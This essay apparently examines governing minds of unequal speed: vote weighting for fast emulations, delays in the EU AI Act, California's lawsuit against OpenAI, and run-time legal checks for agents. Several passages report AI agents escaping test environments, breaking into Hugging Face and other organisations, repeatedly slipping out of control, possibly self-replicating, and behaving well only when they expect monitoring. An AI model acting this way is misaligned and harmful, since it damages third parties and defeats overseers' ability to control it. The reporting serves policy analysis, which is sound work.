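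That last reply does little to help an opponent of speed-weighted votes. During one term of office, a kilo-em performs a thousand times as many computations as it would at human speed. If welfare depends on those computations, its stake may still grow with k. It would not if clock time is the right measure. Mogensen finds that view more plausible than it first appears but does not try to establish it.

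A supporter could also argue from autonomy, without relying on how long anything feels. Suppose a law forbids people to change employers, and over four years it stops a human from doing so twice. An em at k = 1,000 that made such choices at the same rate per subjective year would be stopped 2,000 times in the same period. One can reasonably doubt, though, that autonomy is a matter of counting choices.

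### Equal standing

Some philosophers would give everyone the same vote whatever their stakes. Relational egalitarians care above all that people relate to one another as equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes two of them. Kolodny says that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say, and Anderson says that each citizen is entitled to the same number of votes. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* similarly argues that political fairness requires power to be distributed equally.

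The first of these works nevertheless defends weighted votes, arguing that people with different stakes can have different weights and still relate as equals. This is more plausible when the weights change from one question to the next. If you have more votes on the school and I have more on the road past my house, neither of us outranks the other. A weight based on k would favour the same citizens on every question, and in Hanson's cities those citizens would already have the higher rank.

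There is also a practical case for giving each person one vote. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the political theorist Jon Elster lists groups that have claimed to be superior to everyone else, including the rich, the old, the educated and the nobility. When many such groups compete, he writes, "only quantity can emerge as a peaceful focal-point solution". They can agree on one vote per person because no group has to admit that another is better. But this assumes that everyone agrees on what to count. Counting people works for humans because no one can make a thousand adult voters overnight, but someone could manipulate the number of ems.

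### Caps and shared votes

As a compromise, the state could cap each voter's weight, but a clan could evade the cap by running more copies at a lower speed. If no em in the example could have more than ten votes, the 2,000 kilo-ems would have 20,000 votes between them, or about 2% of the total. But if they slowed down to k = 10, they could use the same hardware to run 200,000 copies with ten votes each, which would give them two thirds of the votes again. A cap on the whole clan would stop this, provided that the state could tell who belonged to which clan.

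Shulman and Bostrom worry about the number of digital minds rather than their speed. They note that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a vast majority of fast-reproducing digital minds to political control, including control over welfare payments and property rights. To test what would be fair, they ask what humans would do if they could duplicate themselves. They expect that humans would change their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Humans could require people who make copies to share their own vote with them, or limit reproduction through permits or by requiring parents to post a bond for their offspring's needs. Shulman and Bostrom think that rules humans would accept for themselves may also be acceptable for digital minds.

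A contributor to *Ideas wanted* had proposed much the same for votes. Everyone who has a vote now would keep it, and anyone who makes a copy would split their vote with the copy. If copies start with their original's opinions, the balance of power changes only when somebody changes their mind. Speed does not affect how much a vote counts, so nobody has to monitor it. The state needs only a reliable record of who copied whom, which Hanson expects ems to want anyway.

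Splitting one person's vote among their copies becomes a problem when the copies grow apart. If the 2,000 ems in the example descend from 20 people, they share 20 votes, or a hundredth of a vote each. Two copies at k = 1,000 could spend 40 subjective years apart in about two weeks of calendar time, and would by then be different people with very little say. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017), a study of how many votes to give the delegates of unequal constituencies, finds that the critical factor is how much people differ within each constituency compared with how much the constituencies differ from one another. By analogy, a clan whose members disagreed as much as strangers would have a better claim to separate votes than one whose members always agreed.

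Sharing also doesn't work for an AI that wasn't copied from a person, because there is no original vote to divide. The forum proposal covered biological copies too, so human parents would have to give part of their votes to their children.

Another contributor suggested making new copies wait to vote until they had diverged from the original, and someone compared this to the 18 years that human children wait. At k = 1,000, 18 subjective years pass in less than a week, so a clan could still make its voters shortly before an election. If the state counted calendar years instead, a kilo-em would wait 18,000 subjective years. Critics in the thread added that ems could design their copies not to diverge.

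One proposal in the thread would replace elected leaders with a composite mind made from memories that every citizen contributes. Duplicate memories would count once, so copying oneself would bring no extra influence. But a fast em accumulates more distinct memories per calendar year than a slow one, so the composite would bring back something like speed-weighted votes unless every citizen contributed the same amount.

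### Separate chambers and separate calendars

A state could also give humans and fast ems separate chambers and require both to approve a law. In the example, this would stop the ems from imposing a law with their two thirds of the speed-weighted votes, and the humans from imposing one with their 99.8% of the equal votes. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that institutions that restrain majorities, such as federalism, need not be departures from democracy. He thinks that treating them as departures fails to explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. Humans could be such a minority if votes were weighted by speed, and ems could be one if votes were equal.

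Two chambers would favour whichever side liked the existing law, since that side could block any change. The fast chamber might also have to wait decades of subjective time for the slow one to consider a bill. The state would have to decide which chamber should include an em at k = 8, which may have more in common with a human than with a kilo-em.

The commenter who first raised this problem objected to the length of a government's term, which extra votes do not shorten. An em at k = 10 with ten votes still waits 40 subjective years to remove a bad government. An election every 146 days, with one vote in each, would serve it better. Schneier on Security's *Reimagining Democracy* (2025), an essay on redesigning representation, asks whether some American officials should serve for ten years and others for ten days, and whether voters could be grouped by age instead of by where they live. A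 state could likewise group voters by speed and let each group elect its officials on its own schedule.

This would work best for matters that affect only one group, such as the rules inside a fast community's virtual offices. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend local government on the same principle, that people with no stake in a decision should have no power over it. But the two groups would also share an electricity supply, a tax system and a court of appeal. If kilo-ems elected delegates to a joint legislature every 35 hours, a human delegate would face about a thousand successive em delegations in one four-year term. The ems could quickly replace a delegate who made a bad bargain over electricity, but would still have to wait for the humans to agree to a new bargain.

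## The EU AI Act and the pacing problem

No legislature has yet had to govern minds faster than its members' own, but the European Union has spent more than five years regulating a technology that kept changing in the meantime. Its AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness.

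### From GPT-3 to agents

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which people mostly used to complete text. OpenAI launched ChatGPT nineteen months later, while the European Parliament and the Council, where member states vote, were still working on the bill. Lawmakers then added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and so have no single intended use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that this late addition left the rules underspecified.

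| Interval | Length | OpenAI models released in it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (April 2021) to ChatGPT (November 2022) | 19 months | GPT-3.5 |
| ChatGPT to the Act's entry into force (August 2024) | 20 months | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| Entry into force to the Commission's enforcement powers (August 2026) | 24 months | o1, o3, GPT-5 and later versions |
| Enforcement powers to the first high-risk duties (December 2027) | 16 months | not yet over |

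Version numbers are a rough measure, since companies choose them. Changes in how people used the models are easier to see. People first used them to complete text, then to hold conversations, and then as agents that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Lawmakers addressed the shift to conversation while they could still amend the bill, but the shift to agents came after they had finished.

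The high-risk duties were supposed to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Six days before the first date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These duties will therefore first apply to recruitment software more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

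Other parts of the same law moved much faster. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the platform X after sexualised fake images made with its Grok tool spread there, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. By the end of June, Parliament and Council had both approved a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), a little over ten months after the investigation opened. Enforceable rules for general-purpose models came 44 months after ChatGPT, a wait that a digital mind at k = 10 would experience as almost 37 years.

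### Why law falls behind

The sociologist William Ogburn described the general pattern in *Social Change* (1922) and called it cultural lag. Tools and machines change first, and the customs and laws that have to fit them change later. In one of his examples, factory machinery had injured American workers for decades before most states passed workers' compensation laws in the 1910s. Until then, an injured worker usually had to prove the employer's negligence under rules that judges had developed for small workshops.

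David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why it is hard for legislators to act sooner, as Ogburn's account seems to recommend. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. In April 2021 nobody drafting the AI Act could have studied the behaviour of today's agents. By 2026 they could, but companies were already using agents to write software and run parts of their business. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

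The legal scholar Gary Marchant puts more of the blame on institutions. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he describes legislation as often gridlocked, regulation as frequently ossified and courts as slow, while technology accelerates. Some problems then fall under outdated rules and others under none. He thinks either slowing the technology or speeding up the law could close the gap. Even some people who run AI companies now support slowing the technology. Marchant's account fits the AI Act only in part. European lawmakers passed a long and contested law in a little over three years, so they were not gridlocked. Much of the trouble came afterwards, when other bodies had to turn the law into detailed requirements.

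### Four problems behind one metaphor

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the image of a race between law and technology because it implies that each is a single thing whose progress can be measured. She notes that many inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no new law. She distinguishes four kinds of legal problem that other inventions can cause.

- Lawmakers may need a special rule for something that was not possible before.
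- Existing rules may be uncertain when applied to the new conduct.
- Existing rules may cover too much or too little.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

All four appear when one applies the AI Act to agents. The Act contains hardly any rules specifically for controlling agents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that neither the Act nor its accompanying code of practice requires a model-level emergency stop.

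It is often unclear which of the Act's duties apply, because the heaviest ones depend on a system's intended use and an agent may have no fixed use. For example, the Act treats AI in "educational or vocational training" institutions as high-risk, but it is unclear whether a company that uses an agent to train its own staff counts as one. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% could not be conclusively classified. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if such uses remain foreseeable. The guidelines would settle many cases without a vote by any legislature.

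The Act also covers too little. Agents depend on tools such as browsers and payment services, which determine much of what an agent can do. The suppliers of these tools are often neither "model providers" nor "system providers" under the Act, so most of its duties don't apply to them.

The Act's section on human oversight requires that a person be able to understand a high-risk system's behaviour, override it and halt it "in a safe state". This makes sense for a program that scores loan applications but is harder to apply to an agent, which may act faster than anyone can follow. The agent may have sent the money or deleted the files before someone presses the stop button, leaving no safe state to return to. Even where oversight is possible, the Act requires providers to design the oversight measures but does not clearly oblige the businesses using the system to carry them out.

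The rules on performance have a similar weakness. High-risk systems must be accurate, which can be tested when each case has a right answer. But Gardhouse and colleagues imagine an agent that must weigh efficiency, equity and local priorities when allocating scarce housing assistance, and no test set contains the correct allocation. Some public bodies and companies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but an agent's behaviour may change after the assessment.

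A popular remedy for the pacing problem is technology-neutral law, which avoids naming particular techniques so that it will also fit later ones. Bennett Moses argues that this may treat existing technologies fairly but does not protect a statute against technological change. The AI Act supports her argument. It defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system with "varying levels of autonomy" that infers how to produce outputs, and this definition covers most agents. But the duties attached to it do not fit agents well, because they were designed for products with a stable purpose and a stable level of risk.

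She recommends looking beyond drafting to the whole legal system, including agencies, courts and law reform bodies. Her four problems need different responses, since guidance can clear up an uncertainty in months while a false premise may require a new statute. But the metaphor of lag still has some merit, because slowness makes all four problems worse. For example, a false premise in the oversight rules would do little harm if a legislature could rewrite them every month.

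### Enforcement since August 2026

In July 2026, weeks before the Commission's new powers began, AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

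The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August.) One set of requests asked about security, outside testing and post-release monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself and eventually order changes or impose fines.

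On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It asked how many there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Almost four months after the Hugging Face attack, the regulator was still trying to establish what had happened. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing (interview in ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Most of the delay therefore came before officials knew what to look at, so working faster would not have helped them much.

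The Commission's powers may not cover the incidents, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and these agents were being tested. Lawyers quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think the exemption puts such testing outside those powers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) covers a related question, whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. It gives four ways the Act might apply and several objections, including the research exemption. This uncertainty is a clear case of Bennett Moses's second problem. The EU's Court of Justice could resolve it, but a ruling usually takes more than a year.

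The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice had proposed 100 staff for the unit that enforces the general-purpose rules. Gardhouse and colleagues put the office's pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and at least $241,000 for senior experts in the European offices of leading AI companies. Slow recruitment procedures and pressure to balance nationalities also make posts harder to fill.

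By late November, campaigners wanted more than requests for information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter urging EU leaders to use the full range of enforcement powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also want officials to be able to check companies' claims about their models, since the most demanding duties rely on self-declarations. It is too early to call the Commission's enforcement a failure, because requests for information are the normal first step.

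### Slow procedure or political choice?

The AI Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed. It gave companies and authorities another 24 months to prepare for the first high-risk duties, and the Omnibus added 16 more. Slightly more than half of the wait for those duties therefore falls after the legislature had made its decision.

The first 39 months look mostly like slow procedure. Parliament and Council had to agree on a text about an unfamiliar subject, and ChatGPT changed that subject halfway through. Some of the delay was also useful, because a law passed in mid-2022 would have had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators chose the 24 months to give firms time to redesign their products and member states time to set up authorities.

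The last 16 months are harder to classify. The Omnibus's preamble attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards translate a word like "accuracy" into something an engineer can test. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from European standards bodies, whose members come largely from industry, and in mid-2026 they were not expected before the final quarter of the year. This is a procedural delay of more than three years. But the Act lets the Commission issue its own binding specifications if standardisation fails, so postponing the duties was not the only option. The legislators also chose fixed dates instead of starting the duties a set time after the standards appeared. If the standards arrive by the end of 2026, about a year of the postponement will remain.

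The speed of the Omnibus is further evidence that the pace of lawmaking is a choice. The Commission proposed it in November 2025. Its preamble lists an opinion from the EU's economic and social committee in March, another from its committee of the regions in May, Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The same ordinary legislative procedure took about 38 months for the original Act and seven for this one. Amending a law is easier than writing it, and the approaching August deadline put pressure on everyone. Even so, European procedure evidently allows a contested change to AI law within a year when enough governments and members of Parliament want it.

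A postponement also has lasting effects, because high-risk systems put on the market before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could be exempt for years. Systems that public authorities use face stricter rules.

Faster legislators would have shortened only part of this process. If minds at k = 1,000 had done all the reading, arguing and drafting, most of the 39 months and the years of standards work might have shrunk to days. Firms would still have needed the preparation period to redesign their products, unless they were fast as well. Disagreement about how much regulation Europe should have would also have remained, since thinking faster doesn't guarantee agreement.

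### Five remedies

Legislators and lawyers have proposed several ways to keep rules current without passing a new statute for each new technology. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, which should force legislators to look at it again. The EU tried this in 2021, when Regulation 2021/1232 let messaging services scan for child sexual abuse material under a temporary exception to privacy rules. The exception was due to end in August 2024, but Parliament and Council had not agreed on a permanent law by then, so they extended it to April 2026. The clause made them return to the subject, but they still had to use the slow procedure that had made a temporary law attractive. A sunset clause can also end a rule through deadlock, as happened on 3 April 2026, when the exception expired because Parliament and Council had failed in March to agree on a further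 extension.

Regulatory sandboxes help with Collingridge's problem of early ignorance. Under the AI Act, they let a company test a system under a regulator's supervision, before or during its release. An authority might watch a hiring agent rank a few hundred real applications and learn where the rules are unclear before thousands of employers depend on it. Sandboxes need staff that the authorities are struggling to hire. They also work less well for agents than for ordinary software because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, some agents appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they do not.

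Legislators can also put the details most likely to age in an annex or threshold and let the executive amend them, which is a modest form of standing delegation. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so attracts extra duties, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The Commission can change that number, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This is far quicker than the Omnibus, but three months is still two and a half subjective years for a mind at k = 10. The power is also narrow. The Commission can add new high-risk uses within the eight areas that the Act lists, such as education and employment, but it cannot add a ninth area or stop the classification from depending on intended use, so it cannot correct the false premises about agents.

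Codes of practice have done better on agents than the Act itself. The Act left the details of its general-purpose rules to a code that independent experts drafted in nine months with more than a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Providers who follow the code are presumed to comply with the law. Under the code, they should test models with the tools an agent would have and assess the risk of losing control of them, a risk the Act hardly discusses. Twenty-four providers had signed by mid-2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta had refused.

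This speed and detail had drawbacks. The Act gives model providers a leading role in drafting the code, and critics complained that several large American companies had privileged access near the end. The final text often lets providers choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate" and justify the choice. That flexibility helps a code remain workable for the next generation of models, but makes a breach harder to prove. Of the five remedies, a code backed by a statute still has the best record here, because the Commission can enforce the underlying duties against companies that refuse to sign.

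Purely voluntary commitments are the fastest to make. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

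The accord overlaps in substance with the AI Act, which already requires providers of the most capable models to bring in outside experts. An American company that ignored its auditor would risk bad publicity and perhaps the President's displeasure. In Europe, a provider that neglected outside testing could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, if the Commission found out and the model was not still exempt as research.

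## California's suit against OpenAI and law applied at run time

The break-in at Hugging Face, over which the European Commission is questioning OpenAI, also led to the first lawsuit by an American state over cyberattacks by AI agents. About 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the platform in July 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, a French account of the state's complaint, reports that they took some 17,600 actions in two and a half days and occupied Hugging Face's security team full-time for two weeks. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. A digital mind at k = 1,000 would have lived through more than three centuries in that time, though nobody has shown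 that these agents experienced anything.

Together, the agents acted about once every 12 seconds. If they shared the work evenly, each took only about 25 actions, so the pace came from the number of agents rather than the speed of each one. Five people on duty at a time, each checking one action a minute, could have kept up if they had known which agents to watch. But by California's account, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

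### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised the public strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, failed to provide them, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The second is public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

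Much of the case depends on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that warning signs appeared from 26 May and that OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July without closer monitoring. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the larger figure counts the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

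Bonta wants a court order to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. He also wants the company to restore money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the complaint names two, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both, they would owe $400,000, a negligible sum for a leading AI company. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions, they would owe $88 million.

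OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their own systems broke into places they should not have. The fact that other labs share the problem may affect what counts as reasonable care, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

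No court has ruled on either claim yet. OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the state will not have to prove the attack, but the state must still show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading and that its testing amounts to a nuisance.

Hugging Face has indicated that it will not sue, so a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, brought its own case on 29 September under California's anti-hacking law. The nonprofit does not claim to be a victim. Its founder decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to Politico's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the nonprofit's case "completely without merit".

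### Why a late penalty can still deter

A court that rules years late can still change what happens today, if the people deciding whether to run a test expect to answer for it. Those people live on calendar time. Suppose a safeguard costs C and lowers the chance of an incident by p. After an incident, a court makes the firm pay L with probability q, but only after t years, and the firm discounts future money at a rate of r per year. The safeguard then pays for itself when

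C < p × q × L / (1 + r)ᵗ.

At r = 5%, a four-year wait reduces deterrence by only 18%, while halving q reduces it by 50%. Courts' reliability in finding the responsible firm can therefore matter more than their speed. Very long waits still weaken deterrence. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers in 2000, and the case, which came to rest on public nuisance, settled for $305 million in 2019. At the same rate, a 19-year wait reduces deterrence by about 60%.

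The result is very different for a fast mind. Suppose a digital mind at k = 1,000 discounts penalties by only 0.1% per subjective year. A four-year wait is 4,000 subjective years for that mind, so the penalty loses 98% of its weight.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives other reasons to doubt that sanctions will deter AI agents. An agent's motives may be unlike those of a human or a company, so it might not care about losing its assets or being switched off. Developers may be reluctant to build agents that a sanction could put out of operation. And if agents become more capable than humans, humans may be unable to enforce sanctions against them.

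Courts can avoid these problems by holding the firm responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The paper adds that negligence depends on whether a firm could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. A firm therefore cannot excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable, and every published incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

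### Where liability stops working

Some harms are irreversible. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) lists power grids and hospital systems among the possible targets that worry the state, and a penalty would not bring back a patient who died in a blackout. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, so penalties give it no added reason to avoid a disaster ten times worse than one that would already bankrupt it.

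A court order may come too late to prevent even a repeat incident. On 20 September, about two months after the attack, an OpenAI agent again left its test environment, and staff took two more hours to intervene. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was suspending training. According to the complaint, it ended the suspension on 1 October, before California had filed its suit.

Liability also requires an identifiable defendant. OpenAI came forward in July, but Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. Every incident that stays hidden lowers q. Harm is harder to trace when agents from several firms cause it together, and tracing may be impossible if an agent copies itself onto machines without their owners' knowledge. Blycha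 and colleagues cite an October 2026 warning from Anthropic researchers that models may be able to replicate without access to a data centre.

Finally, the actor may have changed or disappeared by the time of judgment. A company can retrain or delete an experimental model long before trial, so an order about that model's behaviour might not apply to any model still running. Bonta avoids this problem by asking for an order about the company's methods. If the defendants were digital minds, there might be no lasting company to sue. One of Hanson's spurs, the copies that end after a short task, would be gone within hours. An em that ran at k = 1,000 throughout a four-year case would be thousands of subjective years older by the end, and punishing it might be more like punishing a distant descendant than the original offender.

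### Checking the law before each act

In November 2026, Blycha and colleagues published the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a design for checking the law before an agent acts. Under AULA, a company would go through four steps to use a purchasing agent.

1. **Registration.** The company enters the agent in an independent registry as a "legal object" and anchors it to an identified legal person, in this case the company itself. It can register data in the same way.
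2. **Legal instruments.** The company attaches "smart legal instruments", machine-readable documents that set out what the agent may do. One might allow orders of up to $10,000 at a reasonable price. A cryptographic link ties the instrument to the agent, and a "legal context clause" brings in the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply.
3. **A verdict at run time.** When the agent tries to place an order, software evaluates the instrument against the law in force at that moment and returns a verdict. It can check the $10,000 limit mechanically. To decide whether a price is "reasonable", it has to interpret what the word means in context.
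4. **Revocation.** If something goes wrong, the company withdraws the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal kill switch".

The scheme could work at the speed of agents. If each check took a tenth of a second, 17,600 checks would take about half an hour of computing. A mind at k = 1,000 would experience each check as a 100-second wait. The scheme would also keep a route to the courts, because every registered agent can be traced to a legal person. A contract that enforces itself on a blockchain may not offer that route.

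But an intruder has no reason to ask for a verdict. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among AULA's limits, and this limit is serious because the agents most likely to do harm may be unregistered. The scheme could have stopped the July attack only if the agents had been unable to act without passing the check. A business can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but that does not stop them from breaking in.

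The paper also lists drafting as a limit. A legal instrument will allow whatever its drafters forget to forbid, and a word like "reasonable" is easy to misinterpret. If one verdict in a thousand were wrong, 17,600 actions would produce about 18 wrong verdicts. The errors might not be independent. Kolt expects agents that write and interpret law to rely on a handful of underlying models, so one model's mistake could appear in many places at once.

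Checking acts one at a time would miss some harms even if every verdict were right. Kolt warns that billions of agents could make rapid small decisions that are destructive together, even if each is harmless. For example, ten thousand purchasing agents might each lawfully order a month's supply of the same medicine, leaving none for anyone else.

Ordinary courts would still hear some cases, since Blycha and colleagues concede that some common-law liability would remain. They name consistency after the act as another limit. A judge might find a firm negligent two years after the software approved an action by the firm's agent. The software's approval would be useful evidence of what the firm knew, but it would not settle the case. They also leave empirical validation and a formal threat model as open questions, so their claim that economies will need some form of AULA is so far a forecast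 by its designers.

AULA treats an AI system as someone's property, which is a further problem if the agents are digital minds. This may suit a purchasing program, but a mind with interests of its own would be unable to trade or work once its owner revoked its authority. AULA lists personhood among its limits. It also leaves open who would govern the registry, and whoever did would have great power over such minds.

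Kolt discusses an alternative that needs no checkpoint, which is an agent that takes what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view" toward the law. Hart held that people in a healthy legal system treat the law as a standard for their own conduct and do not merely avoid punishment. An agent with this attitude would obey the law even when nobody was watching, and might respect its purpose as well as its wording. Kolt thinks it is an open question whether anyone can build such an agent. Tests for this attitude would have the same problem as regulatory sandboxes, since an agent may behave well only while it expects to be monitored.

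### Rules nobody has time to read or challenge

The run-time check finds the law in force when an agent acts, so a registered agent can follow a rule that changed an hour ago as easily as one that has stood for a century. This removes a practical reason for keeping the law stable. Kolt warns that AI systems that write law could make it unstable by producing new rules so fast that humans never know what the current law is. If lawmakers at k = 1,000 amended a rule once per subjective year, a new version would appear about every nine hours, and a human shopkeeper could break the law by doing what was legal the night before.

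Kolt draws on the legal philosophers Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz, who saw stability as one of the things that distinguish government by law from government by command. People also need to be able to understand and follow the rules. Kolt thinks that rules which adapt continuously to each situation would lack the generality and publicity of law and would amount to arbitrary power. A state could partly meet this objection by requiring a notice period for any rule that binds humans, but fast minds would then have to wait.

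Kolt also warns that AI agents could make possible what he calls "perfect enforcement", in which even trivial breaches are detected and punished. Police and regulators now catch only some offences because they have limited staff and attention. Kolt fears that perfect enforcement would end civil disobedience and obstruct legal reform, since people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before a court had heard them.

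A check before the act could go further by preventing the breach altogether. In 1961 the US Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives, partly because the state hardly ever enforced it. Estelle Griswold and a doctor, Lee Buxton, then opened a birth-control clinic in New Haven. The police arrested them, a court fined them $100 each, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban as it applied to married couples. If software had blocked the clinic's first order of supplies, Griswold and Buxton would have had no conviction to appeal.

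AULA might still leave a way to challenge the law. A refusal would be a dated decision about an identified person, and a court could review it if the legislature gave people the right to contest it. But the refusal would stand while the court considered the case. Griswold and Buxton waited more than three and a half years for their ruling, and in that time a mind at k = 1,000 would live through more than 3,500 years.

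A legislature could let a registered person override an agent's refusal and answer for it in court afterwards, except where the act might cause irreversible harm. That would preserve test cases like Griswold's and keep the absolute block for the harms that later liability handles worst. But somebody would have to decide which harms are irreversible before the act, and at the agent's speed.

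## The Federal Reserve as a faster decision-maker than Congress

A legislature that cannot decide fast enough can give a faster body a standing delegation. The legislature sets a mandate, which states the body's goals and limits, and then lets it decide each case without another vote. Congress has delegated monetary policy this way to the Federal Reserve, or Fed, the central bank it created in 1913. Federal law tells the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, and the Fed's Open Market Committee chooses the interest rate. Unlike temporary emergency powers, this authority does not expire when a crisis ends.

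### March 2020

The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year. On 3 March 2020, two weeks before the next one, it cut its target rate by half a percentage point because of the coronavirus (Federal Reserve, 2020). Markets kept falling, and by the following week investors were struggling to sell even US government bonds, which they usually buy in a panic.

According to the transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, the staff first offered large loans to bond dealers, who took only about $100 billion. On Friday 13 March the staff bought $37 billion of government bonds, by far the most they had ever bought in a day. The committee met by video at 10 a.m. on Sunday, with an announcement already planned for 5 p.m. It cut its interest rate by another full point, to almost zero, and ordered purchases of at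 least $500 billion of government bonds and $200 billion of mortgage securities. Eight days later the Federal Reserve promised to buy whatever amounts the markets needed. It also announced programmes to lend up to $300 billion, with $30 billion from the Treasury to absorb losses.

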